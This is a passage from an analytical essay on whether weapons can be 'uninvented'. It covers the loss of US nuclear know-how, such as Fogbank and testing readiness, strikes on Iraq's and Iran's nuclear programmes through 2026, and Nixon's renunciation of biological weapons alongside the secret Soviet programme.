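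The remaining concession was that a group that wanted only one crude weapon might need much less skill than the well-documented programmes, which had all treated their first bomb as a step towards a modern arsenal. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group could make a crude bomb if it obtained the nuclear material, though no one is known to have tried. According to a more cautious analysis that he later co-wrote, the group would need people with expertise in several distinct fields and would probably still run into trouble.

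These concessions make the thesis more modest than the word "uninvention" suggests. The two researchers wrote in The Independent that countries could reinvent nuclear weapons after disarming, but that it would be much harder than commonly thought. They compared the need for skill to friction, because it slows everything down. If a country had to relearn the skills and produce new nuclear material, other countries might discover its programme before it had a bomb.

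Suppose intelligence agencies have a 30 per cent chance each year of discovering a secret programme. They would catch 30 per cent of programmes that take one year, 66 per cent of those that take three and 83 per cent of those that take five. Losing skills that take a few years to rebuild could therefore make cheating much riskier.

Weapons-design skill would become scarce only decades after disarmament, because a designer who was 35 when the last bomb was dismantled could still advise a new programme 30 years later. Scarcity would therefore offer the least protection in the early years, and countries would have to trust each other most then, while their former weapons scientists were still in practice and inspection was new.

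### Fogbank

Weapons laboratories can lose skill even when their governments want to keep it. After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, it tried to preserve its arsenal and its bomb makers' knowledge, but the bomb makers kept ageing. The anthropologist Joseph Masco, quoted in a review in Foreign Policy In Focus, described the effort as a "deep freeze at 1992 levels".

Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead carried by American submarines, is the best-known example of lost know-how. Production had ended, and in the early 1990s officials decided to dismantle the factory. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, needed more Fogbank when it began refurbishing the W76.

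*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that the NNSA had lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank. The NNSA had recognized the problem and planned to build a new factory early enough to sort out any difficulties, practise in an existing pilot plant and consider a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, the agency didn't use the pilot plant as planned, and it didn't turn to the substitute until late. It spent $69 million on the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

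A notorious passage in a GAO report said that the NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the agency's reply, in which it denied having forgotten the recipe but admitted that the loss of experienced staff had made it harder to start again. The NNSA had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008, and said that the new material was at least as good as the old.

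Supporters of a new generation of warheads cited Fogbank as proof that old ones would become impossible to maintain. Opponents said it didn't prove that. In a post, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the auditors had found terrible management rather than missing expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, discussing the Los Alamos article "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" in *Curating the Stockpile*, thought that the agency had only needed to give the work some priority.

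The auditors found both poor management and a loss of expertise. Better management might have avoided the delay, but the agency needed a plan for relearning the process because so many of the people who knew it had gone. The Fogbank case therefore supports the claim that skill disappears within about 20 years of disuse. It also suggests that a rich country with a working weapons industry can recover one lost process fairly quickly, but a disarmed country might have to recover many at once.

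### When every specialty has to survive

Nuclear testing involves more kinds of skill than making Fogbank did. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes how the United States tried to remain ready to test after 1992. President Clinton required the laboratories to be able to conduct an underground test within two to three years of an order. The laboratories ran training exercises and kept a list of retired experts they could call back.

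The teams dispersed anyway, and much of the equipment fell into disuse. A 2021 study from Johns Hopkins University concluded that the country would struggle to test within the required time. John Hopkins, a retired Los Alamos manager, thought the laboratories would have to reinvent the whole process. The government's own 2017 plan was more optimistic, allowing only six to ten months for a simple test with some of the usual procedures waived, but five years for a test to develop a new capability.

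Ritchie also cites Geoffrey Steeves, a US Air Force officer, who counted 15 specialties needed for an underground test, ranging from drilling and security to nuclear chemistry. Benjamin Sims, a researcher at Los Alamos, argued in 2007 that weapons skill is more fragile because it is spread over many specialties.

In nuclear weapons work, one missing specialty can stop everyone else, whereas one holdout was enough to keep the skill of home brewing alive. If each of *k* specialties independently has the same chance *p* of surviving, the chance that all of them survive is *p*^*k*.

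| Chance that each specialty survives | All 15 survive | All 20 survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 86% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 46% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 21% | 12% |

If each of 20 specialties has a 0.9 chance of surviving, all 20 survive only about one time in eight. On average, though, only two would be lost. A government that wanted to rebuild its bombs could put its best people onto those two, much as the NNSA did with Fogbank.

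The result also depends on how many people hold each skill. Suppose that each expert has a 50 per cent chance of still being available, and that a specialty survives if at least one of its experts is. With three experts in each of the 20 specialties, the chance that all the specialties survive is about 7 per cent. With five it is 53 per cent, and with ten it is 98 per cent. Skills also used in civilian work, such as drilling, would be very hard to lose. Gaps are most likely in work that only weapons laboratories do, where a few retirements can remove half the experts.

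Real specialties don't disappear independently, since a single decision to close a laboratory or to preserve its specialties would affect many of them at once. The formula also overstates the loss if people can find another way to do a job. Sims thought that weapons skill was changing rather than vanishing. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the Livermore laboratory, divided the history of weapons science into "charismatic", "routine" and "virtual" periods. In the virtual period, scientists can't test a bomb, so they reinterpret old test data and rewrite old programs for new computers.

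It is hard to know whether the new skills are as good as the old ones. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years from 1958. Former weapons scientists told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their colleagues came to believe the computer programs completely, especially after some of the older staff left. When testing resumed, one test showed that the scientists had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which raised doubts about many of the country's weapons. A laboratory that doesn't test may therefore lose some of its judgement without noticing. In a 1993 discussion, one Los Alamos scientist found it scary that there would be "no shortage of people" willing to certify untested weapons.

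### Unmaking a weapons industry

MacKenzie and Spinardi focus on the skills of designers and production workers. Ritchie looks at everything else a country needs to keep a nuclear arsenal, including factories, budgets, military careers, laws and the belief that the weapons are worth having. In his view, this system lasts only as long as people maintain it, and a country disarms irreversibly by letting it break down, which he calls "unmaking" a weapons complex.

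He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline from research on abandoned technologies. In weak decline, people stop making a product but could easily start again, because the equipment and skills remain. In strong decline, the experts have gone, the equipment has been destroyed or reused, and no organization connects what is left. A country could still rebuild after strong decline, but with great difficulty.

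The American nuclear weapons industry began to decline in the 1990s, although nobody had decided to disarm. With the Soviet Union gone, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, and ambitious officers had less reason to specialize in them. The weapons laboratories found it hard to recruit. Environmental and safety problems closed the Rocky Flats factory in Colorado, which ended production of one type of warhead. The government estimated that moving the factory's work elsewhere would take at least 12 years. A uranium plant in Tennessee shut down in 1994 after breaches of safety rules and restarted only later in the decade.

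A government can't order people to forget how to build nuclear weapons, but the American experience suggests that it can let the know-how fade by no longer hiring weapons scientists and letting those it has move on to other jobs. This requires much less cooperation from the scientists than asking them to renounce what they know.

But the United States then reversed much of the decline. Sims and the sociologist Christopher Henke, in work that Ritchie discusses, call this "repair". The government spent heavily on laboratories and computer simulation, and gave weapons scientists the new mission of maintaining the existing stockpile. The decline had alarmed officials, and Congress had repeatedly ordered studies of how to keep expertise, but more spending was still enough to stop it. Some of the evidence for the decline also comes from politicians and retired laboratory managers who wanted more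 spending on nuclear weapons and may have exaggerated it.

The collapse of the Soviet Union required more deliberate action. The United States feared that weapons, materials or unemployed scientists would end up in other countries, so it paid to secure and dismantle parts of the Soviet arsenal. It also helped set up science centres in Moscow and Kiev that funded civilian projects for former weapons scientists. Russia diluted uranium from retired warheads and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations. Ritchie cites this as an example of how governments can create new institutions to manage the end of a weapons programme. But the aim in Russia was to shrink and secure the arsenal, and Russia kept a large one.

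Other work treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. A 2011 study for VERTIC, a British organization that researches treaty verification, ranked forms of disarmament by how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. The scale runs from taking warheads apart but keeping the components to also giving up all the means of making them. Ritchie would extend it to include limits on civilian nuclear industry, since a country with power reactors or nuclear submarines could rearm more easily. This would be a much larger sacrifice, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries have signed, guarantees its members the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and many governments want more of it to replace fossil fuels.

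Ritchie accepts that no arrangement can guarantee that disarmament will be irreversible. A disarmed country determined to rebuild its weapons, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so. He still thinks disarmament could be "adequately" irreversible. He doubts that a country could keep an idle weapons industry ready for decades, which some people propose as a way to deter others from cheating. The United States had difficulty staying ready to test nuclear weapons, which supports his view, although a country that feared its neighbours would probably try harder.

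### Would anyone want it back?

David Barash, an evolutionary biologist, argues that technologies disappear when people find them useless, even though the knowledge of how to make them remains. If governments came to see nuclear weapons as useless, it would hardly matter that people still knew how to build them.

MacKenzie and Spinardi reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They thought that controls on nuclear material and the loss of weapons-making skill could help uninvent nuclear weapons but would not be enough, and that governments would also need to find their interests better served without the weapons. They did not expect persuasion alone to achieve this.

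An obsolete technology stays abandoned because nobody gains much by reviving it. If one factory went back to making gas lamps, its competitors wouldn't have to follow. But nuclear weapons might become useful again as soon as one country rebuilt them, because its neighbours would then have a reason to want them too. A government could consider the bomb useless in a disarmed world and still start work on one if it discovered a rival's secret programme.

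## Destroying nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran

Other countries acted against the nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran while the two governments were still interested in nuclear weapons. They bombed nuclear sites, sabotaged machines and killed scientists. After 1991 they also sent inspectors into Iraq with the authority to destroy what they found.

Such attacks are rare. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, counted only three aimed specifically at a nuclear programme. They hit a plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007.

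Critics of these attacks say that bombs can't destroy knowledge, so the target will rebuild and want a weapon more than before. Supporters say that equipment and experienced people take years to replace, and that the delay is worth having.

### The raid on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq the research reactor known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Israel first tried to stop the project by sabotage. In April 1979 its agents damaged the reactor's core with explosives at a French factory, and they may also have murdered three engineers working for Iraq. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli jets destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had operated.

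Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as many as 15 years. The analyst Jeremy Tamsett argued more cautiously that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved so difficult to produce that Iraq had no bomb by the 1991 Gulf War.

The political scientist Dan Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that the Osirak reactor would have given Iraq a bomb. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium. The CIA estimated that the reactor could produce about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8, while Tamsett assumed 25. French technicians worked at the site every day, and secret production would have used so much extra fuel that France, which supplied the fuel, would probably have noticed and stopped deliveries.

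Reiter also thinks the raid made Saddam more determined. Three months later Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was gone.

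The growth of Iraq's nuclear programme is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it came much later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq set up an enrichment office in January 1982 with no more than several hundred staff. According to *Nuclear*, a volume of the group's 2004 report, Iraq took serious steps to build the necessary facilities only in the late 1980s, near the end of its war with Iran. That war could explain much of the growth.

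Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route. In her account, Osirak was meant to teach Iraqi scientists skills they could later use on a better reactor without inspectors. She found that political support for a weapon before the raid was "inconsistent at best" (quoted in *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, The National Interest).

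This conflicts with a claim by Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi physicist, that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb, but several people accused Hamza of exaggerating. Braut-Hegghammer's judgement that Iraq stood "on the threshold" of a nuclear capability by 1991 seems to overstate Iraq's progress. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had produced only micrograms of enriched uranium and was running a single centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine for enriching uranium, on a test stand. David Albright, a former inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

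On this evidence, the raid probably both removed a reactor that would have trained Iraqi scientists and gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb.

### Disarming Iraq after 1991

American and allied aircraft bombed nearly all the key Iraqi nuclear sites they knew about in the Gulf War. They missed the main centrifuge research centre and a planned centrifuge factory. After the war the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its programme and sent in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a new UN commission.

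Iraq began by hiding the programme. At the end of May 1991 Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the official in charge, ordered his staff to move incriminating equipment and papers. He also told a senior scientist to keep at least one full set of the nuclear documents. That summer inspectors seized parts of enrichment machines. Iraq admitted having a large programme and dug up buried equipment for the inspectors to destroy. In September the inspectors seized documents that exposed Al Athir, the planned site for designing and assembling weapons, and they demolished it the following spring.

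Iraq gave a fuller account only after Kamil defected in August 1995, when it handed over a large collection of documents and equipment. It still withheld a full set of centrifuge documents that German engineers had supplied.

The inspectors destroyed much that the bombers had missed, but the work took more than four years and depended on a defection. They could question scientists but could not remove their knowledge.

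Saddam Hussein tried to preserve his nuclear scientists' knowledge. From 1992 his government moved the scientists, often in groups, to state companies where some of the work resembled their old jobs. It stopped them from leaving Iraq, and in the late 1990s it raised their pay. Some worked on an electromagnetic gun that was supposed to shoot down aircraft. Saddam's former scientific adviser, Amir al-Sadi, thought the gun was probably a worthless project that somebody had invented to get funding.

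The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq's ability to resume work on nuclear weapons had steadily declined anyway, and found no sign that the work had resumed after 1991. Charles Duelfer, who led the survey, said that Saddam "was further away in 2003 than he was in 1991" (Salon, 2004). To make enriched uranium for a bomb, Iraq would have had to redevelop its manufacturing methods, build thousands of centrifuges and learn how to run them. Al-Sadi said that the younger scientists couldn't tell the difference between showing that an idea worked and being able to mass-produce it.

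Mahdi Obeidi, the former head of Iraq's centrifuge programme, had kept papers and components, and another scientist had kept material from a different enrichment programme. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam hoped to develop a nuclear capability again, mainly because of Iran.

Iraq is the best evidence that a state can lose weapons skill while its experts are still alive and its ruler wants to keep those experts. But Iraq had never mastered enrichment, so it had less skill to lose than a country with working enrichment plants. UN sanctions also stopped it from buying equipment, and its scientists had to help rebuild a ruined country.

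Disarming Iraq did not reassure its enemies. Inspectors left in 1998 and didn't return until late 2002. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation into the war, British intelligence judged that the IAEA had "effectively dismantled" the nuclear programme. But British intelligence had "very little intelligence" about what Iraq was doing, and still judged that Iraq was pursuing a weapon. American intelligence agencies also wrongly believed that Iraq had restarted its programme, and the United States invaded in March 2003.

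### Iran before June 2025

Iran started its nuclear programme with American help in 1957, but Western involvement ended with the 1979 revolution. In 2026 the head of Iran's nuclear regulator told the journalist Judith Perera, for *Iran Advances Its Nuclear Programme*, that the country had learned from the cancelled contracts "how to rely on ourselves".

Iran had outside help with enrichment. In February 2004 A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's programme, admitted supplying Iran with equipment, according to CNN's *Iran’s Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts* (2026). But the Iranians solved some problems alone. *Physics Today* reports that many of their early centrifuges broke apart until they traced the fault to a small mistake in assembly. They lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work.

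In 2009 and 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Iran replaced an estimated 1,000 of them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

Between January 2010 and January 2012 attackers killed four Iranian scientists and engineers, Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan. Iran blamed Israel. Another scientist, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a car bomb in November 2010 and became head of Iran's atomic energy organization a few months later. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israel regarded as the leader of Iran's past work on weapons.

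The 2015 nuclear agreement removed more than any of these attacks had. Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, took down about two-thirds of its centrifuges and agreed not to enrich beyond 3.67 per cent. American officials estimated that it would now need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and restored sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the agreement's limits one after another. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent, and reaching 60 per cent takes most of the work needed to get there.

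### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations to the agency. That day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing before they could. The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Natanz, Isfahan and the plant under a mountain at Fordow. The fighting stopped two days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to a November 2026 report in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

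Israel also killed scientists, including Abbasi, some of them in their homes. Its military said in June 2025 that it had killed 11, while Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said at least 14.

Officials disagreed widely about how far the strikes had set Iran back.

| Date | Who gave the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June 2025 | Gideon Sa'ar, Israeli foreign minister (before the American strikes) | At least two or three years' delay to a bomb |
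| 24 June 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked preliminary assessment | A few months' delay |
| 25 June 2025 | John Ratcliffe, CIA director | Years to rebuild several key facilities |
| 29 June 2025 | Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Some enrichment possible again within months |
| 2 July 2025 | Sean Parnell, Pentagon spokesman | One to two years' delay |
| January 2026 | Unnamed American officials | About two months to restart centrifuges, if Iran recovered its buried uranium and had working facilities |

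Some of these estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Iran might restart a few centrifuges in two months but still need years to replace everything it lost. The officials quoted in January, whose estimate the Russian news site Mail.ru relayed, also said Iran would need at least several more months to make a weapon.

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In Cairo on 9 September, Iran and the agency agreed terms for new inspections, but UN sanctions returned later that month. On 20 November the agency's board demanded an account of Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. These events appear in an IAEA report of November 2026, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026).

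By February 2026, satellite images showed new roofs over bombed buildings at Natanz and Isfahan, the Greek news site Enikos reported. Iran and the United States held talks in Geneva that month, but on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They also hit more nuclear sites. The most intense fighting ended in April, but the two sides reached no settlement.

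In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. In October Grossi said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. Iran let inspectors visit its Bushehr power station. But according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a deputy foreign minister said on 15 November that they couldn't return to the bombed sites until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's demands. The deadlock continued into December.

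### The missing uranium

In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it still couldn't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. By the agency's usual measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that the agency had also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels.

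Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the 440.9 kilograms is an estimate of what Iran had on 13 June 2025. The agency can't check this estimate, but that doesn't prove that Iran has diverted any uranium. Grossi said in March 2026 that much of the most highly enriched uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Inspectors also don't know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is, or whether it contains any uranium.

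Before the attacks in June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day and knew where the uranium stockpile was. Because of the bombing, nobody outside Iran can now locate it for certain. Iran may have lost a great deal if it can't reach the uranium. But if it can, it could finish the enrichment in a small hidden plant, and other countries would have much less warning than before the attacks.

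### What bombs can remove

Bombs are best at destroying machines. They destroyed most of Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, and even a country that makes its own centrifuges needs time and factories to replace thousands of them. But the delay is shorter if the country has spare machines or parts at sites that were not bombed.

Nuclear material is harder to deal with from the air. In Iraq, inspectors took control of the known uranium and could count it. Iran sent nearly all its enriched uranium abroad under the 2015 agreement, whereas the strikes left enriched uranium somewhere underground. Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's security chief, said in November 2026 that not "a single particle" would leave the country, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Will Not Allow Enriched Nuclear Material to Leave the Country* (2026).

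Documents are easy to hide and copy. Iraqi scientists hid theirs from inspectors who could enter almost any building. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of nuclear papers from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel learned a lot about Iran's past work, but the theft wouldn't have stopped Iran from using any copies.

Practised skill is easier to lose. Most of Iraq's scientists survived, but they fell out of practice over 12 years. Israel tried to get the same result in Iran in a few days by killing a whole group of experts at once. Zarka argued that this had set Iran back by years, because the remaining experts had less experience.

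He may be right about weapons design, which few people practise. Even the United States had few good weapons designers, so losing 14 designers could leave a serious gap in a smaller programme. The effect on enrichment is probably much smaller, because Iran had operated centrifuges for nearly two decades and many engineers and technicians had been involved. Physics Today noted that Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites by 2003, although running a power reactor is a different job from designing a bomb.

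Experts quoted in February 2026 by the Greek news site Newsbeast said that bombing can't eliminate Iran's scientific know-how, its materials or its political will to rebuild. This is true of the know-how as a whole, but it is a poor argument against any particular attack, since a government might accept that the knowledge will survive and still want a two-year delay. The argument for an attack is also incomplete unless its supporters say what will happen during those two years. Saddam couldn't simply start again after the bombing in Iraq because sanctions and seven years of inspections followed, whereas the bombing in Iran ended inspections.

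### Killing scientists

The killings of Iranian nuclear scientists from 2010 to 2012 and in 2020 are very hard to defend under international law. Iran and Israel were not openly at war, and a government can't lawfully kill someone in another country for what they know or might build.

The rules are different in war, but scientists who are not members of the armed forces are still civilians. An attacker may target civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under guidance the International Committee of the Red Cross issued in 2009, designing and making weapons doesn't normally count, though some of the experts it consulted doubted that this should protect a scientist whose knowledge could decide a war. Israel argues that the men it killed were working towards a bomb that would threaten its existence. The men had no chance to contest that, and in March 2025 American intelligence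 agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Some of the strikes on scientists' homes also killed their relatives.

Before the killings began, Ahmad Shariati, a physicist at Alzahra University in Tehran, raised a moral objection. His *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"* (2008) replied to the Physics Today article, which had recommended closer tracking of where foreign scientists train. Shariati thought this reasoning had no natural stopping point. He argued that if countries may control dangerous knowledge, they will also want to control chemistry, biology and parts of mathematics. If other people then worked out the forbidden knowledge for themselves, the only remedy left would be force, "even if necessary by getting rid of the scientists" and destroying their libraries. He compared a world divided into those allowed to know and those forbidden to know with apartheid.

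The Physics Today article had not proposed killing scientists, and most governments that restrict nuclear training have never done so. But Shariati was right that restrictions on teaching can't stop people from discovering things, as the Iranians did with their centrifuge fault.

He also argued that it would be wiser to reduce regional tensions than to restrict knowledge. He defined three probabilities for a given country: *K*(*T*), that it has the knowledge to make a nuclear weapon before time *T*; *H*(*T*), that it has a weapon by then; and *U*(*T*), that it has used one by then. He argued that *K* will approach 1 as science advances, but that *H* and *U* depend on politics and need not rise. As he defined them, though, all three can only stay level or rise, because anything that has happened by one date has also happened by every later date. The argument still works if it is about how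 high each probability will be by a particular date. But it doesn't count delay as a benefit, and delay is the whole purpose of attacking a programme.

Killing scientists can also make verification harder. Inspectors need to know who works on what, and a government has a reason to keep them out if it suspects them of passing names to its enemies. In November 2026 the United States offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the offer could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi had to promise that inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

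### Does an attack strengthen the wish for a bomb?

Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests that the effect of attacking a nuclear programme depends on how advanced it is. A country at an early stage may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, but one that can already produce its own bomb material has more to rebuild with, and influential people who want to continue. In 2011 she named Iran as a country where an attack might speed up the work.

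An attack can delay a country's work on a bomb but also make the country more likely to decide to build one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has a 5 per cent chance each year of deciding to build a bomb, and would then need one year to do it. An attack lengthens the work to four years, but it might also triple the yearly chance of the decision to 15 per cent.

| | Bomb within 5 years | Bomb within 10 years |
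|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19% | 37% |
| Attack, with no effect on the wish for a bomb | 5% | 26% |
| Attack that triples the yearly chance of a decision | 15% | 62% |

If the attack doesn't change how much the country wants a bomb, the country is less likely to have one after both five and ten years. If the attack triples the yearly chance of a bomb, the country is slightly less likely to have one after five years but much more likely after ten. The attacker can strike again to extend the delay, as the United States and Israel did after eight months, but each round may make the country want a bomb more.

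*Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025), an opinion article written during the June strikes, warned that Israel might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. Iran had not obviously rushed to build one by late 2026. The report relayed by Mail.ru said that Western intelligence had found no enrichment to weapons grade and no work on a warhead by January, and Grossi saw no rebuilding in October. This is only weak evidence against the prediction so far, because fear of another strike could be holding Iran back, and a secret programme would avoid the bombed sites that satellites watch.

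Khamenei always denied that Iran wanted a bomb and said that Islam forbade weapons of mass destruction, but his enemies doubted his sincerity. Since his death they have had to guess whether his successors feel bound by the same prohibition, and the inspectors who might have told them still have no access.

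## Biological weapons and a ban without inspections

On 25 November 1969, while the United States still had a large biological weapons programme, President Richard Nixon announced that the country would never use such weapons and would destroy its stock. He asked for nothing in return, although the Soviet Union had made no similar promise and American officials knew little about what its laboratories were doing. Joy cited the decision as a precedent for relinquishment, and it is a clear exception to the claim that no holder will disarm first without assurance.

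### Why Nixon gave them up

Nixon's government studied the question for more than six months. Many officials doubted that biological weapons would be much use in war, because they act slowly and nobody can be sure whom they will infect. In his announcement, Nixon called their consequences unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and warned that they might cause global epidemics.

The United States also had other ways to deter an attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so it didn't need germ weapons of its own.

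Some advisers worried more about other countries acquiring biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, argued that American research was showing the world how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it had little use for a cheap alternative and a lot to lose if poorer countries acquired one.

Nixon also had a political reason to give up biological weapons. Historians at the U.S. State Department write that his announcement was meant to prepare the Senate to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. He kept the chemical weapons, and his formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), required officials to stop using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and to refer separately to a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme.

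If a country would be better off without a weapon whatever its rivals do, it can give the weapon up without knowing what they will do. Nixon seems to have thought this was true of biological weapons. He didn't think it was true of nuclear weapons, and keeping those made it easier to give up biological ones.

### What the United States removed

In February 1970, Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The government destroyed its whole stock over three years, according to the arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker's book review *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Part of the main research centre, Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer laboratory, as Byron (2012) recounts for the Richard Nixon Foundation. The production plant in Arkansas became a federal centre for toxicology.

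In 1975 Senate investigators learned that a CIA official had kept a small quantity of toxin despite the president's order to destroy it.

The government also continued defensive research because it wanted vaccines and treatments in case another country attacked, and this work kept some of the skill in practice. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist in the army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attack used skill that the United States had good reasons to preserve.

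### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and Nixon sent it to the Senate that August. It came into force in 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. They also promise to destroy any weapons they have.

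This wording makes the ban depend largely on purpose. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much of the same equipment, and a laboratory may need dangerous microbes to test a treatment. Von Neumann's point that useful and harmful techniques are hard to separate applies more to biological weapons than to nuclear weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, as Russia does now. The later Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors. It has helped eliminate entire declared stockpiles, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

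The United States could accept a weak treaty because it had already decided to disarm, and any Soviet restraint would be a bonus. The Soviet government was unwilling to admit foreign inspectors at the time, so the realistic alternative may have been no treaty.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it expanded the work after signing the convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. The whole programme, including military laboratories and other ministries, employed tens of thousands of people, with estimates of up to about 60,000.

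In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a nearby military laboratory but couldn't prove it, and some scientists, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. The team published the finding in 1994.

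The scale of the programme became clear only when insiders left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let each other's experts visit their sites. Some visits took place, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The American government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

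### Was the American decision a mistake?

The Soviet Union broke the treaty for about 20 years, so a signature was not enough to justify trust. The lack of inspections also seems to have made honest behaviour hard to believe. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the American renunciation was a lie, and that he changed his mind only after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. People who ran an illegal programme had an obvious reason to suspect the other side of cheating, but the Americans had also given them little evidence to the contrary for more than 20 years.

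None of this makes Nixon's decision a mistake. The Soviet programme existed while the United States still had its own, so American biological weapons hadn't deterred it. The United States kept its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union never attacked it with germs. Continuing the American programme would also have trained more people in the work and produced more results for other countries to copy.

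Nixon might have won a stronger treaty if he had kept the weapons until the Soviet Union accepted inspections. But Soviet leaders resisted foreign inspection of their military sites until the second half of the 1980s, and an American government that openly doubted the weapons' value couldn't have demanded much for them.

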